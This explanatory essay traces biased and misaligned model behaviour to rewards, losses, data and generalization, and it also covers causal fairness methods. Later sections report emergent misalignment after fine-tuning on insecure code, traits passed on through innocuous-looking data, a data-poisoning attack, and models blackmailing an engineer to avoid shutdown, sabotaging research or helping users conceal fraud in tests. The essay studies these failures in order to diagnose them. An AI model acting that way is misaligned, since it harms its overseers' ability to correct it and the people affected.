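A reward can also favor something its designers never thought about. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits. ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more often. Nobody at the company found this very alarming until GPT-5.4, when the increase was larger.

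OpenAI then noticed that the creatures were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. This personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But instructions to be nerdy and playful might bring out a habit the model had learned from the web, so this argument is not decisive by itself. The company's audit of its rewards is better evidence. It compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets, compared with the roughly 50% we would expect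 if creatures made no difference.

This explained the Nerdy responses but not the other third of the mentions. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so OpenAI tracked how often the creatures appeared during training with and without those instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, which suggests that the habit had spread from responses with the instructions to responses without them. An internet trend would not easily explain this rise, because the pretraining text was already fixed by then.

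The habit could then pass from one model to the next, because developers often use a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics. The fault that had started in one model's objective was now also in the next model's data. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

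Someone who used influence functions on GPT-5.5 might well have traced its goblins to those fine-tuning examples. That would have been correct, but it would not have revealed the reward that helped put goblins in the examples.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex not to mention such creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The goblins did little harm, unlike the flattery in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw in 2025. But the effect of the reward was unusually easy to trace because "goblin" is such a rare word.

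### Can the right objective make a model worse?

The obvious remedy for a wrong objective is to write down what people really want and train the model on that. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found cases where this backfires. Suppose doctors consider missing a case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm. Developers often build such a preference into training by giving errors on pneumonia X-rays 99 times as much weight in the loss. Autor and colleagues compared this with training on the ordinary log loss and adjusting the predictions afterwards. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of q, the adjusted prediction is

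99q / (99q + 1 − q).

A probability of 10% becomes 92%, and a probability of 50% becomes 99%.

The later adjustment gave better results than weighted training, even when Autor and colleagues judged both models by the weighted loss. Over five training runs, the average weighted loss for pneumonia was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with the adjustment, about 7% lower. In the six other tests, which covered other chest conditions and ordinary photographs, the average loss was 1.4% to 27% lower with the adjustment. The final diagnoses improved less, and for two of the chest conditions they did not improve.

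Their explanation is that a loss gives a model two kinds of incentive, one for choosing an answer and one for learning to tell cases apart. Weighting the loss can weaken the second. Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and we weight pneumonia cases by 1.98 and all others by 0.02. These weights are scaled so that a model that predicts a 50% chance of pneumonia for everyone has a loss of 0.693 with or without them. With the weights, the model can cut its loss to 0.056 by predicting 99% for everyone, without learning anything about X-rays. Learning to separate patients with an 80% chance of pneumonia from those with a 20% chance then lowers the loss by only another 0.008. Without the weights, learning the same distinction lowers the loss by 0.193, so training pushes the model much harder to learn it.

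The doctors' preference still has to be applied at some stage. Autor and colleagues found that models trained without weights and left unadjusted did worse on the weighted loss than models trained with weights. They also note that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are extreme, so training without weights and adjusting afterward may not be better for every task. Where it is better, the developers' mistake is applying the doctors' preference during training, even though they described it accurately and have no wrong records or poor proxy to correct.

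### Is a label part of the data?

One could object that most of these are faults in the data. A label is a column in the file like any other, and Obermeyer and colleagues describe their remedy as changing "the data we feed the algorithm". The weights in a loss can also be moved into the data, because training minimizes a sum of losses over the examples, and an X-ray with a weight of 99 adds as much to that sum as 99 unweighted copies of it. Autor and colleagues point out that developers can use either method.

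The preference pairs that made OLMo 2 comply with harmful requests are ambiguous in the same way. We can say either that they were labeled badly or that their labels accurately reflect a bad grader's judgments. No experiment on the finished model could distinguish between these descriptions, because both describe the same training.

The line between data and objective is therefore partly a convention, but it is still useful because the two kinds of fault need different repairs. To tell them apart, we can ask whether the pattern would survive if every label perfectly measured what it is supposed to record. An algorithm that predicts costs would still underrate Black patients even if every hospital bill were correct to the cent, so its developers need to predict something else. In the company whose assessors wrongly marked down a fifth of the qualified applicants in group B, perfect measurement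 would close the gap, so the company needs to reassess those applicants.

This test doesn't always give a single answer, because people can disagree about what a label is supposed to record. If the company's label means "qualified", 120 of its entries for group B are false. If it means "judged qualified by our assessors", every entry is true and the company chose a poor target. Either way, the company can improve the assessments or replace them with another measure, such as job performance after hiring.

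Some patterns require fixing both the training data and the reward. If OpenAI had only filtered the creature words out of its data, the reward would probably have made the goblins reappear in the next round of training. New models would also have kept learning to mention goblins from older models' answers if OpenAI had removed only the reward.

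## Is the fault in how the model generalizes?

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins also spread to answers that OpenAI's reward had never covered. Every model has to generalize beyond its training examples, because new applicants and prompts differ from earlier ones. But it can generalize in ways that the records or rewards it was trained on don't support.

To find out whether a model has copied a pattern or strengthened it, we can measure the pattern's strength in the training data and in the outputs, then subtract the first number from the second. Zero means faithful reproduction, and a positive number means amplification.

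### Measuring amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, made this comparison for a model that describes pictures. Their main dataset, imSitu, labels each picture with an activity and with the person doing it. For each activity, they calculated the share of pictures in which that person is a woman:

b(cooking, woman) = c(cooking, woman) / [c(cooking, woman) + c(cooking, man)],

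where c counts pictures. In the training data, the share for cooking was 0.66. The researchers trained a model to predict the activity and the person together, then ran it on new pictures from the same source. Among the pictures it labeled as cooking, the share of women was 0.84, so the amplification was 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18. Men had been a third of the cooks in the data and were only 16% of the cooks in the predictions.

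Cooking was an extreme case. Amplification averaged 0.05 over 212 activities, and 0.072 over activities in which one sex accounted for more than 70% of the training examples. Only 45.75% of the activities showed any amplification.

The model had to give one answer for each picture, which can turn a slight difference in likelihood into a definite prediction. Zhao and colleagues therefore adjusted the model's predictions without changing the data or the trained weights, aiming to keep the sex ratio for each activity within five percentage points of the training ratio. This reduced the average amplification by 40.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, however, the predicted share of men rose only from 16% to 20%.

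*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) works out how amplification depends on a model's mistakes, for programs that grade students. Suppose human graders gave high scores to 30% of English learners and 50% of other students. A model wrongly gives high scores to 2% of the learners and 6% of the others, and wrongly withholds them from 8% of the learners and 4% of the others. It therefore gives high scores to 24% of the learners and 52% of the others, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 28. The extra 8 points are the 4-point difference in undeserved high scores plus the 4-point difference in missed ones. A model that makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups therefore does not amplify the gap, however many mistakes it makes.

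Even simple models can amplify a disparity in their training data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) trained a logistic regression on the dataset associated with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. A ratio comparing outcomes for two racial groups, where 1 means equality, fell from 0.48 in the data to 0.37 in the model's predictions.

### When prompts differ from training captions

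The subtraction can mislead if the data and the outputs do not cover comparable cases. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) used short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", to generate pictures of people in 62 occupations with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They compared these with training pictures whose captions mentioned the same occupation. On average, the sex ratio was 12.57 percentage points further from an even split in the generated pictures than in the training pictures.

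But the captions differed from the researchers' prompts, which never mentioned the person's sex. More than half of the captions (59.5%) stated it, and they did so more often when it was unusual for the job. Among mechanics, captions mentioned the sex of 68% of the women and 30% of the men.

When the prompt didn't mention sex, 10% of the engineers in the generated pictures were women. Women were also 10% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions didn't state a sex, which are the captions such a prompt resembles. They were 40% of the engineers whose captions did state a sex, and 25% of the engineers in the training pictures overall. Comparing the generated pictures with that overall figure makes the generator look as if it strongly amplified the imbalance.

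The apparent amplification shrank as the researchers made the training captions more like the prompts:

| Training pictures used for the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not state a sex | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |

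With the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure makes the generator look better than it is, because a caption about a "female mechanic" all but determines the sex of the person pictured. For captions that did not state a sex, amplification was 2.05 points, still a small part of the original 12.57.

So most of the apparent amplification came from how the comparison was made. The objection doesn't apply to the cooking example, because there the new pictures came from the same source as the training data. And someone who types "engineer" into an image generator and gets one woman in ten still gets an exaggerated result, even if the generator has faithfully copied how people write captions. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what users type, which would change the data.

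A trained image generator doesn't even have one fixed level of amplification. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, studied diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. At each step, the model computes a direction s(y) for the requested label y and a direction s(∅) for no label at all. Users can strengthen the effect of the label by following

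s(y) + w[s(y) − s(∅)],

where w is a setting called the guidance scale. At w = 0, the model follows the label's own direction. A larger w exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures with that label from other pictures, including any stereotype.

Roos and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits in which each digit usually had its own background color. With weak guidance and few steps, the link between digit and color was weaker in the outputs than in the data, and with strong guidance it was stronger. When they asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of lawyers, changing only the number of steps moved the share of pictures that fit the gender stereotype from 94.9% to 98.7%. Two people could therefore run the same weights with different settings and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model amplifies its data. Roos and colleagues argue that the results with very many steps come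 closest to what the model learned, since taking fewer steps introduces numerical errors. That is a sensible standard for researchers, but users see whatever the chosen settings produce.

### Changing the model while keeping the data

Sara Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, argues that a model does more than reflect the bias in its dataset. She points to choices that developers make after they have the data, such as how far to compress a model, how long to train it and whether to use training methods that protect privacy. These choices can harm groups with few examples in the data while barely changing overall accuracy.

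Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of compression in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*. They trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men 0.85%. In some networks, they gradually set 95% of the weights to zero, a technique called pruning that helps models run on small devices. Accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the rate at which the networks mistook non-blond men for blond rose by 49.54%, compared with 6.32% for non-blond women.

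Those are relative increases from low rates, from about 0.9% to 1.4% for men and from 4.1% to 4.4% for women. The opposite mistake, failing to recognize blond people as blond, increased more for women. Pruning raised the share missed from 63% to about 68% for blond men and from 19% to about 27% for blond women. Counting both kinds of mistake, errors rose by almost the same proportion for men and women. The results for age support Hooker better, since errors rose by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones. Pruning clearly increases errors more for some groups than for others, but the rarest group doesn't have the largest increase on every measure.

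Language models complicate Hooker's case further. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested three models with 11 compression methods. Mild compression preserved well-known and obscure facts about equally well. With stronger compression, the models often lost a larger share of the well-known facts than of the obscure ones, although they still answered questions about the well-known facts more accurately. A model's overall stereotyping score could also stay the same while its preference for stereotypes grew for some groups and shrank for others. These results support Hooker's warning about averages more than her claim about who is harmed.

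Training length can matter because networks usually learn common patterns before rare ones. If a developer stops training when average accuracy levels off, the model may not yet have learned patterns that appear in only a few examples.

Private training has a more direct effect. One common method limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise, to make it hard to tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. Suppose a typical example from a large group has a gradient of length 0.5, while one from a small group has length 5 because the model still predicts it badly. A limit of 1 cuts the small group's gradient to a fifth of its length, reducing that example's effect on the weights, and leaves the large group's gradient unchanged. The noise then hides more of the small group's signal, because it has fewer examples to average over. A classifier trained this way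 to recognize gender can lose more accuracy on Black faces than on white ones.

In all these cases the harm changes while the data stay the same, so the data cannot be the only cause, though they are often one of the causes. If blond men had been as common as blond women in the celebrity pictures, the networks would probably have recognized them better both before and after pruning. LeCun accepted that architecture and objectives could contribute, so Hooker's evidence counts mainly against the stronger view that only the data need fixing.

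Her argument about repair is more practical. Rebalancing a dataset requires developers to know beforehand which attributes will cause trouble and to have complete labels for them and all their proxies. Changing the model may require neither. Hooker and colleagues compared 30 pruned networks with 30 unpruned ones and found the pictures on which the two sets usually disagreed. The networks were right on only about half of these pictures, and people from underrepresented groups appeared in them unusually often. Developers can therefore find many of the difficult cases without labeling anyone's age or sex.

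### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

Fine-tuning can also produce kinds of behavior that are absent from the fine-tuning data. In the original case of emergent misalignment, in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on coding tasks in which the assistant always wrote code with security holes. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant did not warn them. The models learned to write such code, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

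*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen model built for coding. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when users in the training data had asked for the same insecure code for educational purposes. The second comparison shows that the security holes alone were not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant who slips security holes into an unsuspecting user's code is probably malicious, whereas one who helps a teacher need not be. On this account, the model learned to act like a malicious assistant, which would also do other harmful things.

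The insecure code is still one source of the misbehavior, since models trained on secure code did not show it. But the code contains no praise for Nazis. That came from how the model generalized from the examples, probably by drawing on characters it had learned in pretraining.

Developers have tried to prevent this by mixing good examples in with the bad ones, by training on good examples afterward, or by adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior seem acceptable (inoculation prompting). Dubiński and colleagues found that all three can remove the misbehavior on ordinary test questions while leaving it in contexts that resemble the training data.

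To test the effect of diluting harmful data, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Its answers were also harmless when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when they asked for the answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for Python-string answers was still 22.3%.

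Training on good examples afterward worked better. After 10,000 of them, the rate was 0.41% with the Python format, about ten times the rate without it but still very low.

Inoculated models still gave misaligned answers under some prompts. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that it was a malicious, evil assistant. It then behaved well without any instruction, but gave misaligned answers when told to be "maximally truth-seeking". The same instruction had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. Even the educational examples, which had seemed harmless in 2025, made GPT-4.1 give misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the new questions also mentioned a class. For GPT-4o, the rate was 0.3%.

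In one sense, these models learned their data more faithfully than the original ones. Poison appeared only in the fish recipes. A model that added poison to every dish would have a high loss on the harmless recipes, so training favored the rule of adding it only to fish. GPT-4o learned that rule, then extended it from fish recipes to fishing trips and from poison to other kinds of harm. A developer who tested the repaired model only with ordinary questions would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

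### Traits without visible examples

A careful reader could have seen that the insecure code examples were flawed. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a trait passes from one model to another through data that show no sign of it. For example, they made a "teacher" model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect generally required both models to share a base model.

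A short calculation shows how this is possible. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher weights θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, let J be a table that records how much each output would change if each weight increased slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If we train the student to match them by reducing half the squared difference, one step with learning rate η changes its weights by

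ηJᵀJΔ.

The dot product of this step with Δ shows whether the student moves toward the teacher. It equals η|JΔ|², which cannot be negative. So a small step on any input, even one unrelated to owls, moves the student toward the teacher or not at all. A student with different starting weights has a different J and differs from the teacher in many other ways, so matching a few numbers won't necessarily move it toward the teacher's trait.

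Here too, the problem comes partly from the data, because numbers from a teacher without the trait would not have passed it on. But filtering out suspicious words cannot help, because the data contain none. Developers would have to know which model generated the data, and could fix the problem by generating it with a different one. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a related attack in which benign-looking text gives a model a bias against a chosen group.

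### Why did Claude resort to blackmail in tests?

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed diagnosis of one generalization failure in its Claude 4 model. In 2025 it reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, in fictional test scenarios where they could read company emails and act on their own. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for Claude 4's behavior. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, or the model might have generalized badly from other training, such as training for capabilities. Safety training might also have left gaps in which the model fell back on patterns from pretraining.

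They concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, whereas the tests made the model an agent that could send emails. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behavior to the Claude character, and that the model partly left that character when the situation looked like a story. But the model also misbehaved fairly often when the AI was named Claude.

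The researchers also trained several versions of a smaller Claude model further, with rewards for harmless behavior. Misalignment fell during this training, even in the version that had received no special preparation. This is good evidence that safety training had not rewarded blackmail, but much weaker evidence against bad generalization from capability training, because this run used only tasks that target harmlessness.

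The obvious fix was to train on scenarios like the tests. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted temptation reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then trained on new responses in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

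A dataset about one twenty-eighth as large produced a similar result. In it, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant never faced a temptation itself. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, so advice about dilemmas was not enough unless the answers were good. The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a broader assessment of misbehavior.

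That broader result matters because training on the test scenarios can hide a problem. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received this training. The recipes experiment also produced good results on the standard questions and bad behavior elsewhere.

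In another experiment, the researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing safety tasks also helped somewhat, even though the model never needed the tools. This supports the explanation that the earlier training was too narrow.

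Kutasov and colleagues think the model most likely learned to expect bad behavior from AIs by reading science fiction. This is plausible, but the success of the new stories does not confirm it. Stories about admirable AIs give the model a new example to follow, as the swapped labels on OLMo 2's preference pairs did, so they could reduce blackmail whether the tendency came from science fiction, from thrillers about human blackmailers or from capability training. The advice dataset also reduced misalignment without any stories about AIs, and that does not show that a shortage of good advice caused the blackmail.

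The researchers are also unsure what made the stories work. Many stories portrayed characters with good "mental health", such as setting boundaries and managing self-criticism, but any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have had the same effect. As with the web stories about villains, the direct test would be to pretrain one model with science fiction about hostile AIs and another without it.

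The case for gaps in safety training is stronger, because broader training reduced the misbehavior in situations it did not directly cover, though it did not close every gap. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used simulations designed to find new failures and found that recent models from several companies sometimes sabotaged research or helped users conceal fraud. Alignment researchers call it "goal misgeneralization" when a model stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal there. Blackmail may not fit that description if Claude was mainly continuing a dramatic story. Claude's written reasoning cannot establish whether it was, because such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

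## What can causal models of bias separate?

Researchers use causal models to separate the ways group membership can affect an outcome. A company's managers may have looked at applicants' sex when hiring, or they may have looked only at a degree that fewer women had the chance to earn. These two cases can produce the same gap between men and women, but they need different repairs. Comparing the gap in a trained model's outputs with the gap in its training data shows whether the unwanted pattern grew, but not which case produced it.

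A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first, while holding the others fixed, would change the second. The arrows never lead in a circle. Each variable has an equation that gives its value from the variables pointing to it and background factors outside the diagram. To work out the effect of an intervention, we replace one variable's equation with a chosen value and recalculate everything downstream.

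Three kinds of route can link a group attribute to an outcome. The direct route is an arrow from the attribute to the outcome, as when a manager prefers men. An indirect route passes through a mediator, such as a degree, that the attribute affects and that affects the outcome. A spurious route runs through a common cause, so the attribute and the outcome are associated although neither affects the other. For example, recent migration may have made one ethnic group in a city younger than the rest. Employers who look only at experience will then hire fewer of its members, even though ethnicity didn't determine anyone's age.

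The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, recount that the university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, and women sometimes did slightly better than men. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

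Two imaginary departments can reproduce these figures. Suppose one admits 60% of its applicants and the other 20%, regardless of sex. If 60% of the men and 37.5% of the women apply to the easier one, the university admits 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44% of the men and 0.375 × 60 + 0.625 × 20 = 35% of the women. A university with a single department that favored men could have the same admission rates. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, use the Berkeley case to argue that statistical measures alone cannot distinguish such mechanisms, even with unlimited data.

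Comparing people within a category can also mislead. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, discuss an analysis of American police records in which Black people were less likely than white people to be shot during an encounter. Suppose police stop 1,000 dangerous people of each race, 1,000 harmless white people and 3,000 harmless Black people. They shoot 4% of the dangerous people of either race, 1% of the harmless white people and 1.5% of the harmless Black people. Overall, they shoot 2.5% of the white people they stop and 2.1% of the Black people, even though they treat harmless Black people worse both in deciding whom to stop and in deciding whom to shoot.

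Being stopped by police is a collider, a variable that two others affect, here race and how dangerous a person is. Looking only at people who were stopped creates a misleading association between the two. A training dataset has the same problem if it includes only people whom somebody selected, such as those a company interviewed.

### What a cutoff adds

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use the three routes to divide a model's disparity into a part it inherits from the real outcome and a part that arises when somebody turns its scores into decisions. They consider a score S, which is the predicted probability of a yes-or-no outcome Y, and a decision D, which is 1 if S reaches a cutoff and 0 otherwise. They call the difference the margin complement:

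M = D − S.

If the cutoff is 0.5, an applicant with a score of 0.6 has a decision of 1 and a margin complement of 0.4. The decision equals the score plus the margin complement (D = S + M) for every person, under real or hypothetical conditions, so any effect on the decision is the effect on the score plus the effect on the margin complement. This holds separately for each route.

To define the routes precisely, let Y(s, w) be the outcome a person would have with sex s and degree status w, and let W(s) be the degree status that person would have with sex s.

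The gap between men's and women's outcomes is the sum of a direct, an indirect and a spurious effect. The direct effect is how much better women would do if employers treated them as men but their degrees stayed the same. The indirect effect is the further improvement if they also had the degrees they would have had as men. The spurious effect is whatever gap remains between them and the actual men.

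Writing E for an average and putting the group it covers after the bar, the three effects are

direct = E[Y(man, W(woman)) | women] − E[Y(woman, W(woman)) | women]

indirect = E[Y(man, W(man)) | women] − E[Y(man, W(woman)) | women]

spurious = E[Y(man, W(man)) | men] − E[Y(man, W(man)) | women].

Plecko and Bareinboim prove that the best possible score, which is the average outcome among people with the same recorded features, has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the real outcome. If the diagram is right and no unrecorded common cause confuses the comparison, the average for men with degrees is also what women with degrees would get on average if employers treated them as men. Replacing the outcome Y with the score S therefore leaves all three effects unchanged. This is a stricter kind of faithful reproduction than matching the total gap, because every route keeps its strength.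 The "real outcome" here is the recorded one, so if the labels are biased, the score reproduces that bias too.

In their simplest example, a company has hired 49% of women and 51% of men, and its model uses only an applicant's sex. The best score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. With a cutoff at one half, the company hires no women and all the men. The margin complement is −0.49 for women and +0.49 for men, so 2 points of the 100-point gap are inherited and the cutoff adds 98.

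The company gains almost no accuracy in return. Its yes-or-no predictions match the old decisions 51% of the time. If it instead chose at random, giving each woman a 49% chance of a yes and each man a 51% chance, the predictions would match 50.02% of the time and the gap between women and men would stay at 2 points.

A mediator makes the result less obvious. Suppose the chance of being hired is 0.1 + 0.05X + 0.5W, where X is 1 for men and 0 for women, and W is 1 for people with a certain degree and 0 for everyone else. The chance of having the degree is 0.5 + 0.2X. The company therefore hires 35% of women and 50% of men. If it treated women as men without changing their degrees, it would hire 40% of them, so 5 points of the 15-point gap are direct and 10 are indirect.

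The best scores are 0.10 for women without the degree, 0.15 for men without it, 0.60 for women with it and 0.65 for men with it. A cutoff of 0.5 selects everyone with the degree and nobody else, so it selects 50% of women and 70% of men.

| Route | Gap in the real outcome (points) | Added by the cutoff | Gap in the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Indirect | 10 | +10 | 20 |
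| Total | 15 | +5 | 20 |

The cutoff removed the preference for men and doubled the effect of the degree, but someone who compared only the totals would conclude that it made the model slightly worse.

The preference disappeared only because no score was close to the cutoff. Suppose W is instead a test result, spread evenly from 0 to 1 for women and from 0.2 to 1.2 for men. The averages are the same as before, but the cutoff now selects 20% of women and 50% of men. The direct effect accounts for 10 points of this gap and the indirect effect for 20, so both have doubled. If W is the original degree, a cutoff of 0.62 would select 70% of the men and none of the women.

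Plecko and Bareinboim think regulators should take a position on this added part. American employment law sometimes lets an employer use a criterion that disadvantages a group if the business needs it. Under what they call weak business necessity, a model may pass on the existing effect through that criterion, but the cutoff may not increase or reduce it. Under strong business necessity, the cutoff's contribution is unrestricted. If the company can justify asking for the degree, the weak version allows an indirect gap of 10 points and the strong version allows all 20.

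They require both parts to be zero along any route with no such justification. The company in the table treats men and women with the same degree alike, but it would fail this test because its direct effects are 5 and −5. That seems too strict if people use the scores only for these decisions.

They also tried the method on imaginary cases built around three real datasets. One case used records from a Boston hospital to select the half of intensive-care patients most likely to die or to stay longer than ten days. Black patients were less likely than white patients to be selected along the direct route, and the cutoff increased this difference. They were more likely to be selected along the other two routes. A single total would have partly hidden these opposing effects.

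In the COMPAS data, by contrast, the direct effect of race on recorded reoffending was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the commercial score did show a direct effect. This is evidence of a fault in the score itself, because the best possible score would show no more of a direct effect than the outcome does. The evidence is not conclusive, because an effect that looks direct may run through something the researchers did not record. The hospital result has the same limitation, since a handful of measurements cannot capture everything that makes a patient likely to die.

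### The same person in another group

Separating the routes leaves open which of them are acceptable. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a strict rule. A prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership affects changed accordingly. Formally,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a),

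where A is the group attribute, X the person's other recorded features, U the background factors and Ŷ the prediction. The subscript A←a′ means that we set A to a′. To calculate the right-hand side, we infer the background factors from what we know about the person, change the attribute, and recompute the features and the prediction.

Leaving out a sensitive attribute can create the unfairness it was supposed to prevent. In one of their examples, an insurer predicts accidents from whether people drive red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a person's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 2 if they belong to this group. A member with a liking of 5 and a non-member with a liking of 3 are then equally aggressive. An insurer that ignores ethnicity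 will charge the member more, while one that takes it into account can subtract the 2 and charge both people the same.

The easiest way to satisfy the rule is to use only features that the attribute does not affect, but there may be none. Kusner and colleagues had data on 21,790 American law students and believed that race and sex affected their entrance test scores, their earlier grades and their first-year law grades. They therefore assumed a hidden quantity, "knowledge", that was independent of race and sex, estimated it from the data, and predicted first-year grades from it alone. These predictions are fair only if their model of knowledge is right. Using knowledge alone raised the typical error from 0.873 to 0.929, though part of that increase may not be a real loss, since they measured the error against grades they considered biased.

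Counterfactual fairness is stricter than a ban on direct effects. In the example with the degree, sex has no direct effect on the company's final decisions. But if everyone who would earn the degree as a woman would also earn it as a man, one applicant in five would get the degree, and the job, only as a man. The decisions are therefore counterfactually unfair.

### When is an effect unjustified?

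Traag and Waltman leave more room for judgment. They define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and a disparity as a direct or indirect causal effect whose path includes a bias. They apply these definitions to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, an American case about an employer that required a high-school diploma. Race affected who had a diploma, and the court found that the business did not need the requirement. In their terms, the company had a diploma bias, which produced a racial disparity in hiring.

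No data can settle whether an effect is unjustified. Two companies could have identical records that fit the example with the degree, which raises an applicant's chance of being hired by 50 points in both. One company asks for a chemistry degree from chemists, and the other asks for it from people who will answer its phones. Most people would call the effect justified in the first company and unjustified in the second, based on what the jobs require and what employers owe applicants. Even in the first company, the gap in hiring is a disparity if women were unjustly kept from studying chemistry.

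The right repair depends on where the bias is. Traag and Waltman imagine that women do an unfair share of childcare and that employers are less likely to hire people who care for children. A quota for women would narrow the gender gap in hiring. But it would also make men who look after children less likely to be hired and women who don't more likely to be, so it could reinforce the idea that people who want a career should avoid childcare.

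Whether an effect counts as direct depends on how much detail the causal diagram contains. If employers respond to applicants' clothes but the diagram leaves clothes out, the effect of sex on hiring looks direct. Adding clothes as a mediator may make the direct effect disappear, even though the employers haven't changed. The total effect stays the same, so a finding of disparity depends less on such choices than a finding of bias does.

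### Are race and sex separable causes?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the diagrams themselves. Separating the routes requires assuming that each arrow could change while the others stayed the same, a property called modularity. They argue that this assumption fails because many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category.

They compare sex with religion. Going to Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what makes someone Catholic, not effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. In their view, the association between men and mathematics is likewise part of what sex means in our society. If as many women as men applied to study mathematics, sex would mean something else, so asking how Berkeley would treat women in that world may reveal little about discrimination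 in this one.

They add that sex without its social meaning would be a trait like attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected people for their earlobes would be acting irrationally and perhaps cruelly, but the rejections would lack what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

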